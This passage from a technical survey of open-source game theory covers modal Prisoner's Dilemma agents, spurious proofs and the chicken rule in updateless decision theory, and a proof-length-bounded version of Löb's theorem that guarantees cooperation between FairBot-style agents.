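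TrollBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, ends this hope. The best possible result against DefectBot is 1, and an agent gets it only by defecting. TrollBot then defects as well, since PA can't prove the false statement that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, and the agent gets at most 1 from TrollBot. CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot but 0 from DefectBot. An agent that cooperates with Z if PA proves that Z defects against CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot, because it provably cooperates with DefectBot and then defects against TrollBot itself. It too gets 0 from DefectBot. No agent gets the maximum from both. (TrollBot isn't kind to its own copies either. It defects against DefectBot, so two TrollBots defect against each other.)

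The construction behind TrollBot works against any candidate for the best modal agent, and this proves the general result that Barasz and colleagues stated without proving. Suppose X is the candidate, and V is another modal agent that acts differently against some modal opponent W. Take first the case where V cooperates with W while X defects against W. V's cooperation settles at some world n, so PA+n proves it. Let Z be the agent that cooperates if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z cooperates with V but defects against X, because PA+n is sound and so can't prove that X cooperates with W. V therefore gets at least 2 from Z, and X gets at most 1. If instead V defects against W and X cooperates, Z can cooperate when it finds a proof that its opponent defects against W. TrollBot is the case where W is DefectBot and n is 0.

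A different problem is that an agent's quality depends on which opponents are allowed. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that looks for FairBot's exact text can. If we judged agents only against modal opponents, we would rate JustBot and FairBot equally, although only FairBot is safe against all programs.

The WaitFairBots are a third obstacle because any modal agent that defects against DefectBot achieves mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them. Barasz and colleagues did not rule out a weaker standard that still picks out sensible agents. They thought PrudentBot was good enough against the opponents one might expect to meet, but had no formal version of that argument. A later comment on Arbital's page concludes that the evidence is against any "deeply useful form of optimality" for modal agents.

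## What happens when an agent reasons about its own action?

FairBot searches only for a proof about its opponent's move. A player choosing between two moves would more naturally ask what follows from each of them, and Critch and colleagues define an agent along these lines. They call it CIMCIC, for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent". Without a limit on proof length, it looks like this:

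```
CIMCIC(X):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC(X) = C, then X(CIMCIC) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it cooperates, PA has proved the conditional, so the conditional is true (assuming PA is sound). The first half of the conditional is true because CIMCIC cooperates, so the second half, that the opponent cooperates, must also be true.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, although each does so only if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the other's. Let E be "both cooperate". A proof of E can be extended in a few lines to a proof of the conditional each agent is searching for, since a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. So if PA proves E, both agents cooperate. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. The same argument works for CIMCIC against FairBot. Critch and colleagues prove both results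 for agents with large proof budgets.

With no limit on proof length, CIMCIC turns out to be FairBot in another form, for much the same reason as Payor's agent. If CIMCIC cooperates, PA can prove that it does, and this proof together with the conditional proves that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, a proof that the opponent cooperates leads directly to a proof of the conditional. (With a limit the two may come apart, and CIMCIC's match against CUPOD depends on the exact lengths of certain proofs.)

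The conditional is a material implication, true whenever its first half is false, so PA could also prove it by proving that CIMCIC does not cooperate. Against DefectBot, this is the only way PA could prove it. But such a proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, so its conclusion would be false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, as its designers intended.

### DIMCID, an agent that always defects

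A similar-looking agent has no such protection. DIMCID, for "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection from the opponent", is supposed to avoid exploitation by defecting first:

```
DIMCID(X):
    if PA proves "if DIMCID(X) = C, then X(DIMCID) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Critch and colleagues set DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it "easy" and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* showed that this answer is wrong, because DIMCID defects against every program.

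Let p be "DIMCID defects against X" and q be "X defects against DIMCID". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is logically the same as "p or q", written p ∨ q. PA proves each of these lines:

1. p ↔ □(p ∨ q). This is DIMCID's definition.
2. □p → □(p ∨ q). If p is provable, so is the weaker statement p ∨ q.
3. □p → p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. p, by Löb's theorem.

The argument doesn't depend on X, so DIMCID behaves just like DefectBot. For the version with a proof budget k, the result holds against each opponent once k is large enough.

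The mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary English, "if DIMCID cooperated, CooperateBot would defect" is plainly false. But the conditional that DIMCID tries to prove is true simply because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. DIMCID defects because PA proves that it defects, and PA can prove this because such a proof makes DIMCID defect.

The result also settles the sixth open problem of Critch and colleagues, which is to determine what FairBot_k and DIMCID(k) do against each other. They had thought it hard because one agent's search might fail while the other's succeeds. Since DIMCID defects for large k, the statement that FairBot_k tries to prove is false and has no proof of any length, so both defect.

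If PA proved that CIMCIC doesn't cooperate, CIMCIC would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, but if PA proves that DIMCID doesn't cooperate, DIMCID defects and the proof is right. The same paper also studies DIMDID, which defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects". A proof that DIMDID won't defect would make it defect, so it avoids DIMCID's problem. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as one might have expected DIMCID to do.

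### Choosing between 5 and 10 dollars

DIMCID's flaw also affects a much more general design. FairBot and its relatives follow a fixed rule about which proof should trigger which move. An agent for arbitrary problems could instead work out the payoff of each available action and take the best one. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a precise version of this design, which Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses in detail in *UDT with Known Search Order*. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, an approach to problems in which the outcome may depend on what an agent's decision procedure outputs as well as on what its action physically causes.

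In this model, the universe is a program U that returns a payoff, and the agent is a program A inside U. The agent knows the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a payoff u such that PA proves "if A takes a, then U returns u". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, so its searches always end.

The simplest test is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where U returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. PA easily proves both conditionals from U's source code. The agent takes only one bill, so any conditional about taking the other has a false first half and is true whatever payoff it contains.

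Suppose that the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove. For the five it starts with 5, and for the ten it starts with 0. Let F be "the agent takes the five" and T be "the agent takes the ten". PA proves every line of the following derivation:

| | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F → (payoff is 5) | U's source code |
| 2 | the agent records 5 for the five | 1 is provable, and 5 is the first payoff tested |
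| 3 | □F → □¬T | the agent can't take both bills |
| 4 | □¬T → □(T → (payoff is 0)) | a false statement implies anything |
| 5 | □F → the agent records 0 for the ten | 3 and 4, and 0 is the first payoff tested |
| 6 | □F → F | 2 and 5, since 5 is more than 0 |
| 7 | F | Löb's theorem |

So the agent takes the five, because it has proved that taking the ten would yield 0. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the ten. Writers call this a spurious proof, or spurious counterfactual. PA has proved nothing false, so replacing PA with more trustworthy axioms wouldn't help.

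Lines 2 and 5 depend on PA being able to prove the order in which the agent tests payoffs. Benson-Tilsen shows that, with two actions and no ties, such an agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than both the worse action's real payoff and the first payoff it tests for the worse action. Here the first payoff tested for the ten is 0, and the other two numbers are both 5. If the agent had tested 7 first for the ten, it would have taken the ten, although neither bill pays 7.

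Spurious proofs can also arise without a fixed order of payoffs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. The program searches for a proof of the statement X, which says that taking the five pays 5 and doing anything else pays at most 5. If X has a proof, the program finds it and gives it to the agent, the agent takes the five, and X is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent finds the proof valid and takes the five.

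In that example a malicious program supplies the proof, but the same thing can happen by accident. Suppose U carries out a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof that the ten is better has to trace that calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it, so a search that favours short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the calculation instead ended in a payoff of 0, the spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct bill, but only by luck.

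### Playing chicken with the universe

CIMCIC avoids DIMCID's fate because a proof that it won't cooperate would make it cooperate. Vladimir Nesov proposed building the same kind of response into the payoff-maximising agent, for every action. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the resulting agent three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a at once.
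2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is known as playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. It tells the agent to take an action if it has proved that it won't take that action. If PA is sound, the agent never acts on this instruction, because doing so would mean that PA had proved something false.

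It follows that PA can't prove which bill the agent takes. A proof that it takes the ten would also prove that it doesn't take the five, and there is no such proof. The first step therefore makes "The agent takes the ten" independent of PA. The designer wants this independence here, although it was a nuisance for FairBot, which defects against some cooperators because PA can't prove what they do.

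Spurious proofs of the earlier kind are no longer possible. If PA proved both "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0" and "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 10", it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it can't. PA does prove the second statement, so it doesn't prove the first. The agent finds a payoff of 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and takes the ten.

The method of worlds used for modal agents shows how this works. Suppose the first step checks the ten before the five:

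| World | PA proves "not the ten" | PA proves "not the five" | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | the ten |
| 1 | false | true | the five |
| 2 | false | false | the ten |
| 3 | false | false | the ten |

The agent takes the five at world 1 and the ten at world 0, so the first half of each conditional is true at some world below world 2, and neither conditional is vacuously true there. The column settles on the ten, which is the agent's real choice. Because it settles at world 2, PA+2 proves that the agent takes the ten, although PA does not.

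This safety depends on soundness. Slepnev's post assumed that consistency was enough, and a reader corrected him. Suppose that the agent replaces PA with the unsound system that adds the negation of Con(PA). This system proves its own inconsistency, and hence that it proves every sentence, including "the agent does not take the ten". It therefore proves that the agent's first check succeeds and that the agent takes the ten, not the five. But the system is in fact consistent, so it doesn't prove that the agent does not take the ten, and the first check fails. The second check finds a proof that the agent does not take the five, so the agent takes the five.

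### What the repair achieves

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the agent to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 dollars in one box, and a million in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. In the program U, the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's code. PA therefore proves that taking only the second box pays 1,000,000 dollars and that taking both pays 1,000, so the agent takes only the second. The agent also cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA can't prove what either copy does, but it proves that both do the same thing, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

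More generally, if PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the one with the highest provable payoff. Slepnev writes that "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach", so "best action" has a meaning even in a deterministic universe, where the agent could only ever have taken one action.

Benson-Tilsen also shows that if an agent like the one in the 5-and-10 derivation must find the best action whatever the payoffs turn out to be, the first payoff it tests for each action has to be at least as high as every possible payoff. In the extreme case, the agent starts with an infinite payoff, which builds the chicken rule into the order of search. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that the action had an infinite payoff, and the agent would then take an action that PA had ruled out.

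Starting from the highest payoff also gives a version without a separate chicken step, called modal UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic* translates it into provability logic, so that a program can compute its choice with the same fixed-point method used for matches between modal agents. When choosing between a five and a ten, modal UDT takes the ten if PA proves that doing so pays 10. PA does prove this, so the agent makes the right choice, even though PA can also prove which choice it makes. As a result, PA can prove any statement about what taking the five would have paid. *Third-person counterfactuals* attributes this kind of problem to the missing chicken step.

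### Objections

An agent that plays chicken gives up some cooperation. PA never proves which action the agent takes, so FairBot defects against it, and the agent gets at most 1 where another FairBot would get 2. The agent can cooperate with its copies only because PA can prove that they all take the same action without proving which action that is.

Other opponents are difficult because step 2 needs a provable payoff for every action, and Slepnev's agent gives up if it can't find them all. A reader suggested counting unknown payoffs as 0, but Slepnev didn't want to call the result optimal, because such cases often come up in games whose players are in different positions. He judged games between non-identical programs moderately difficult, and wrote of games with unequal payoffs that "we have no foothold at all".

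Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unsatisfactory because the agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule.

A more serious problem is that a conditional can mislead even when PA can't refute its first half. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 is the better choice, but the agent takes action 2:

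1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10", and so proves "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent".
2. PA can verify that the proof in step 1 exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem means that it is inconsistent.
4. If PA is inconsistent, action 1 pays 0.

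PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0". It doesn't do this by proving that the agent avoids action 1, since that statement is equivalent to Con(PA). The post argues that we should trust the intuition that the agent would not have received 0 if it had taken action 1.

The chicken rule doesn't reliably fix this. If the agent checks action 1 first, it takes that action only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0, so it still chooses action 2. If it checks action 2 first, it takes action 2 at world 0 and action 1 at world 1, where PA is consistent and action 1 pays 10, so it chooses correctly. But both orders fail in a universe where action 1 pays 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. The agent then chooses action 2, which pays 5, because in the worlds that determine its choice, it takes action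 1 only where the chicken rule triggers it, and there action 1 pays 0.

The rule is also hard to carry over to agents that don't reason by proof alone. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, so that a brain scan can reveal the choice in advance. The agent might then reach spurious conclusions again by reasoning from facts about the picture. This matters for an agent that treats the link between the picture and the choice as merely very likely. It doesn't affect an agent that uses only PA, because a proof about the picture and a proof of the link would together prove the choice, and the first step would catch that.

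For agents that use probabilities, the counterpart of a false first half is an action with probability 0, because the agent can't calculate an expected payoff conditional on it. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any such action immediately. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one leading framework this may only raise the action's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that decision theory needs an account of what would follow from a logical impossibility. When the agent is a fixed program, "the agent takes the other bill" is such an impossibility.

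## Do agents with a limit on proof length still cooperate?

The agents in the last few sections search through infinitely many proofs or consult a halting oracle, and no computer can do either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers did much of the early work, reported that some readers objected to these infinite methods and worried that some of the results would not carry over to finite computations. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalled that several other people had told him agents with limited searches would cooperate in the same way, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "honestly a little suspicious".

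The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly turns one proof into a longer one. Necessitation, for example, takes a proof of a sentence and produces a proof that the sentence is provable, and the new proof has to describe the old one. If an agent reads only proofs of up to k symbols, any such step might produce a proof too long for it to read. Critch showed that the proofs can be kept short enough for two FairBots with the same limit to cooperate, provided the limit is large enough.

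### A FairBot that always halts

FairBot_k is an ordinary program:

```
FairBot_k(X):
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof that X(FairBot_k) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

With only finitely many strings to check, it always returns an answer (though perhaps not soon).

The limit k has to be on the number of symbols in a proof, not the number of lines, because a line can hold a formula of any length. For example, if every sentence of the form n = n is an axiom, then 0 = 0, 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and so on are all one-line proofs, so a search through all one-line proofs would never end.

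Because length is counted in symbols, every number written in a proof also adds to its length, including k, which occurs in the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot_k". If the agents wrote numbers as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, writing k would take more than k symbols, so that sentence would be too long to appear in any proof within FairBot_k's limit. The theorems below therefore assume a notation like binary, in which k takes about lg k symbols (lg is the logarithm to base 2). A billion, for example, takes 30 symbols.

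### What a small budget misses

Critch and colleagues use CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, to show how much the length limit matters. The proof that DefectBot defects is easy but longer than ten characters, so CUPOD(10) doesn't find it and cooperates by default. CUPOD(10⁹) defects because its limit, around 200,000 pages, leaves ample room for a proof that a hardworking undergraduate could probably write out by hand.

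FairBot_10 defects against CooperateBot because it can't prove in ten symbols that CooperateBot cooperates, and two copies of FairBot_10 defect against each other for the same reason. FairBot_k needs a larger budget to cooperate, but even the smallest budget doesn't make it exploitable, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates.

The match against CooperateBot is an example of how to check whether a proof fits within FairBot_k's budget of k symbols. Let S be the agents' proof system, which includes PA. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains, S can prove the general statement "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k" with a proof of some fixed length N. Proving the statement for one particular k takes a few more lines, which substitute k into the general statement, and their length grows only like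 lg k. The whole proof therefore takes about N + c·lg k symbols for some constant c. If N is 1,000,000 and c is 100, then with a budget of 2²⁰, or about 1,049,000 symbols, the proof takes 1,002,000 symbols and fits. It also fits for every larger budget, because k grows much faster than lg k.

The case of two FairBots is harder, because we can't establish that either one cooperates without knowing whether its proof search succeeds. The agents need Löb's theorem here, and because their proofs are limited in length, they need a version that keeps track of proof length.

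### Löb's theorem with a budget

In a 2016 preprint, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

The theorem concerns a sentence p[k] that mentions a number k, and a budget f(k) that may depend on k. The function f must be computable and must never decrease. Write □_{f(k)} p[k] for "p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols". Suppose that for some number k₁, S proves

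for every k > k₁, □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves

for every k > k₂, p[k].

This holds if f(k) grows faster than lg k, meaning that for every constant c, f(k) is eventually greater than c·lg k. The budget then has room for reasoning about k as well as for writing it down. Critch and colleagues state a weaker condition, which requires this only for *some* positive c, but that can't be enough. A counterexample takes p[k] to be the false sentence k ≠ k and f(k) to be lg k, rounded down. The sentence contains k twice, so writing it takes more than lg k symbols, and no proof of it fits the budget. S can verify this, so it proves □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] for every k, because □_{f(k)} p[k] is always false. The theorem would then make S prove that k ≠ k for all large k.

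Critch calls the theorem "parametric" because it covers all values of k at once. Applying Löb's argument to each budget separately would give a proof for each k, with no guarantee that the proof for budget k had fewer than k symbols. A single general proof has a fixed length, and adapting it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols.

### What each step of the proof costs

The proof follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem but needs a second, smaller limit g(k), which must grow faster than lg k and stay well below f(k). If f(k) is k, for example, g(k) can be √k.

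The proof also assumes that there is a constant e such that, if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols in S, then S can prove in at most e·ℓ symbols that such a proof exists. The proof of existence checks each step of the original proof.

As before, the diagonal lemma gives a self-referential sentence Ψ[k], which this time means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]".

| | Step | Symbols needed |
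|---|---|---|
| 1 | S proves, for every k, that Ψ[k] ↔ (□_{g(k)} Ψ[k] → p[k]). | a fixed number |
| 2 | Substituting a particular k gives a proof of Ψ[k] → (□_{g(k)} Ψ[k] → p[k]). | a multiple of lg k |
| 3 | Suppose Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Joining it to step 2 gives a proof of □_{g(k)} Ψ[k] → p[k]. | g(k) plus a multiple of lg k |
| 4 | Checking the supposed proof of Ψ[k] gives a proof of □_{g(k)} Ψ[k]. | at most e·g(k) |
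| 5 | Joining steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of p[k]. | (1 + e)·g(k) plus a multiple of lg k |
| 6 | For large k, the total in step 5 is below f(k). So S proves □_{g(k)} Ψ[k] → □_{f(k)} p[k], and by the theorem's assumption □_{g(k)} Ψ[k] → p[k]. By step 1, this is Ψ[k]. | a fixed number, for all large k at once |
| 7 | Substituting a particular k into step 6 gives a proof of Ψ[k]. | a fixed number plus a multiple of lg k |
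| 8 | For large k, the total in step 7 is below g(k). So S proves □_{g(k)} Ψ[k], and by step 6 it proves p[k]. | a fixed number, for all large k at once |

The proof could exceed its length limits at steps 6 and 8. In step 6, the proof of p[k] has to fit into f(k) symbols even though it contains both a proof of Ψ[k] and a check of that proof. In step 8, the proof of Ψ[k] has to fit into g(k) symbols, because Ψ[k] refers only to proofs of that length. It fits because step 6 proves Ψ[k] for all large k at once, so the proof for any one k is only a little longer than the general proof.

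The total in step 5 must be below f(k) for all large k, and S itself must prove that it is. Levine calls this requirement "internal domination" and lists it among the things to establish for any specific proof system. For simple budgets such as k or k/2, PA can prove the inequalities by induction.

### Two FairBots with the same budget

Let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let f(k) be k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds one and cooperates, so p[k] is true. S can prove this implication from the source code for every k at once, so the theorem's assumption holds with k₁ = 0. By the theorem, there is a k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k above k₂. Two copies of FairBot_k therefore cooperate for all such k.

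Both copies find a proof within their budgets, because FairBot_k returns C only if it finds one. This proof is the general proof of p[k] for all large k, plus the few lines that substitute their own k.

Critch and colleagues use a smaller f when an agent needs extra steps to get from a proof of the outcome to the proof it is looking for. For instance, CIMCIC(k) needs extra lines, totaling c symbols, to turn a proof that both agents cooperate into a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues therefore set f(k) to k/2. If the proof that both agents cooperate has at most k/2 symbols, at least k/2 symbols remain for the extra lines, which is enough once k is at least 2c. The same f works for two FairBots with different code, because each must derive "my opponent cooperates" from a proof that both do.

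The result also extends to agents that randomise. These agents look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if they find one, they cooperate with probability q. If q is at least 0.5 and the budgets are large, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these are 0.8 and 0.81. However, with independent choices there is a 9% chance that the first cooperates while the second defects, so neither is unexploitable in the strict sense.

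### Different budgets and unfamiliar code

A fixed budget can prevent cooperation when one agent's code is much longer than the other's, and a large enough budget can itself make the code that long. Suppose FairBot_m has a budget of a million symbols and meets FairBot_n, whose budget n is a ten-million-digit number written out in full in its source code. FairBot_m can't write down the sentence "FairBot_n cooperates with me", because FairBot_n's source code is longer than FairBot_m's budget, so FairBot_m defects. The statement that FairBot_m cooperates is then false, so FairBot_n can't prove it and defects too.

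Critch avoids this by increasing an agent's budget with the length of its opponent's code. Let G be an increasing function and ℓ the length of the opponent's source code. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if S proves that A_k cooperates with an opponent whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that the opponent cooperates with A_k. A FairBot that searches through all proofs up to that length is G-fair. The definition doesn't restrict what an agent does when no such proof exists, so CooperateBot is also G-fair, although it is exploitable. DefectBot is not G-fair.

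Critch proves that any two G-fair agents A and B cooperate when both of their budgets are large enough, even if the budgets are very different. The agents needn't share any code. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The code of an agent with budget parameter k has at least lg k symbols. This is normally true, because k appears in the code.
- G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f is a budget that satisfies the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

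The second condition looks odd, but it is there to turn the length of the opponent's code back into an allowance for the opponent's budget parameter. If B_n's code has at least lg n symbols, then G of that length is greater than 6f(n). The argument for cooperation uses this as follows:

1. Let p[k] be "for all m and n greater than k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other".
2. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Substituting a particular m and n gives a proof that B_n cooperates with A_m. The substitution adds a multiple of lg m and a multiple of lg n.
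3. A_m can use a proof of up to m + 6f(n) symbols. For large m and n, the m symbols cover the multiple of lg m. Since n is greater than k, f(n) is at least f(k), so 6f(n) covers both the original proof and the multiple of lg n. A_m is G-fair, so it cooperates.
4. B_n cooperates by the same reasoning with the players exchanged.
5. S can verify steps 2 to 4 for all large k, so it proves □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k]. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it proves p[k] for all large k.

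The allowance needn't be enormous. If f(k) is (lg k)², then 6f(2^ℓ) is 6ℓ², so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An agent with this G would add seven million symbols to its budget for an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code.

This theorem extends the earlier argument for FairBot over CliqueBot to programs that can halt. The designer also doesn't need to know the opponent's budget. As before, S must be able to prove that the opponent responds to proofs in the required way.

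### Can a system check its own proofs cheaply enough?

Step 4 in the proof of the bounded theorem is the only one whose cost depends on the details of the proof system. Critch and colleagues assumed that checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes at most a constant times ℓ symbols, on the grounds that realistic systems allow proofs to be checked in linear time. This is plausible, but it was an assumption about an unspecified extension of PA, along with three others. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* instead specifies a system, the one with two constants for the two actions, and examines each assumption:

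| Earlier assumption about the system | What happens in the concrete system |
|---|---|
| It can express every computable function. | This is true because the system contains PA. |
| It can write the number k in a multiple of lg k symbols. | This is true because the system uses binary numerals. |
| Proofs can introduce abbreviations. | The argument doesn't use abbreviations. |
| Checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes a multiple of ℓ symbols. | A theorem with a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, replaces this. |

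If the work needed to check a proof can grow as the 16th power of its length instead of linearly, doubling the length can multiply the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. If g(k) were still √k, step 4 could take as much as (√k)¹⁶ = k⁸ work, which exceeds the limit of k.

The repair is to choose a smaller g(k), such as (lg k)². This still grows faster than any multiple of lg k, so the proof of Ψ[k] eventually fits. Its sixteenth power is (lg k)³², which k eventually overtakes:

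| Budget k | g(k) = (lg k)² | g(k)¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 2¹² | 2¹⁹² |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰ | 2³²⁰ |

Ignoring all constants, the check would be far too long for a budget of 2⁶⁴, would use the entire budget at 2²⁵⁶, and would use a negligible part of it at 2¹⁰²⁴. The argument works because S only has to check proofs that are tiny compared with k, and any polynomial would do in place of the sixteenth power.

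The argument would fail for a limit of k symbols if the number of symbols needed to check a proof grew exponentially with the proof's length. If checking a proof of ℓ symbols took 2^ℓ symbols, checking one of 2·lg k symbols would take k². The proof of Ψ[k] is at least that long because it has to mention k several times. The general form of Critch's theorem allows the number of symbols needed for checking to be any computable function of proof length, but f(k) must grow faster than the number needed to check a proof whose length is a multiple of lg k.

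G-fair agents would also need a larger allowance with the higher degree. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with its length, f(k) could be (lg k)², but if it grows as the 16th power, f(k) has to grow faster than (lg k)¹⁶. If we take (lg k)¹⁷, the allowance is G(ℓ) = 7ℓ¹⁷. For an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code, that is 7 × 10⁵¹ extra symbols instead of seven million.

The degree-16 theorem takes up about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in the Lean formalization, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models and all of them checked by Lean. Before this theorem was proved, the formalization's proofs of the bounded theorem and of FairBot_k's cooperation with itself assumed that the system could check its own proofs efficiently. Both results now hold for this system without that assumption.

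Cheap checking applies only to proofs that exist. Proving that FairBot_k's search has *failed* may still take far more than k symbols.

### How large does the budget have to be?

The theorem shows that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate whenever k is above some threshold k₂, but nobody knows how large k₂ is. Neither Critch's proof nor the Lean formalization calculates it. Many arguments in the formalization show that a statement is true in every model of the axioms, then use Gödel's completeness theorem to conclude that the statement has a proof. The completeness theorem gives no information about how long that proof is.

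The threshold is computable, though no one has computed it. A program could list all the proofs of S until it found one of "for every k > K, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate", for some particular number K. Such a proof exists, so the search would eventually end, and the proof's length would show which budgets are large enough. But the search would take too long for anyone to expect to finish it.

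The budget at which the argument guarantees cooperation can depend heavily on how many symbols it takes to check a proof. Suppose the general proof of Ψ[k] in step 6 takes a million symbols, and ignore the multiples of lg k. Then g(k) must be at least a million for that proof to fit. If checking is linear and e is 100, we can let g(k) be k/200, so a budget of 200 million symbols is enough. If checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes ℓ¹⁶ symbols, g(k)¹⁶ must be at most k, so the argument guarantees cooperation only for budgets of about 10⁹⁶ or more. The million symbols and the value of e are invented, and the agents might begin to cooperate at much lower budgets than the argument can guarantee. The argument still shows that a threshold exists, but its bound may be useless for choosing a budget.

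The theorem also doesn't cover budgets below the threshold. If two FairBots cooperate at one such budget, it doesn't immediately follow that they also cooperate at the next one.

Levine poses the size of the threshold as an open problem for mathematicians. If S proves □P → P in k symbols, then by Löb's theorem S also proves P, and the problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of P can be, given k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, Levine writes, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first experiment, Levine suggests running a limited proof search in a weak system for two specific agents and recording the smallest proof-length limit at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would indicate whether the required limit grows polynomially with the length of their code.

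For other pairs of agents, there isn't even a general method for calculating the budget each agent needs. The world-by-world calculation for modal agents gives the outcome of a match and the weakest PA+n that proves it, but not the lengths of any proofs. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of provability logic that records how many symbols each □ requires. They would like to add it to Barasz and Herreshoff's program, so that the program reports the budget each agent needs as well as its move.

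## What replaces unprovable statements when proof length is limited?

The outcome of a match between agents with proof budgets is never independent of their proof system S, because a finite check settles whether each search succeeds. But an opponent that bases its move on a failed search also has a budget, and a proof that exceeds it is as useless to the opponent as no proof, so the length of the shortest proof matters, not just whether a proof exists.

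The obvious way to prove that a search failed is to rule out every string of up to k symbols. The number of these strings grows exponentially with k, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and k = 100, there are more than 10¹³⁰. A cleverer argument may rule them all out at once, but it may not fit into k symbols either.

### AntiBot

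*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses a program called AntiBot to show that sometimes no such argument fits:

```
AntiBot_k(X):
    if S proves "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) = D" in at most k symbols:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let s be the sentence "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k".

1. Suppose s has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes s false. But S is sound, so it has no proof of a false sentence.
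2. AntiBot_k's search therefore fails and AntiBot_k defects, so s is true.
3. AntiBot_k halts, so S proves s by checking the whole run. By step 1, every proof of s has more than k symbols.

A search with budget k can fail even when S has no proof of that result in k or fewer symbols. Without the limit, AntiBot's defection against itself would be equivalent to Con(PA), which PA couldn't prove. With the limit, the corresponding sentence has a proof, but not a short one.

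AntiBot is contrived, since it searches for a proof of the move that it then avoids. For more ordinary agents, the outcome depends on the length of the shortest proof in S of a limited form of S's own consistency.

### Bounded consistency statements

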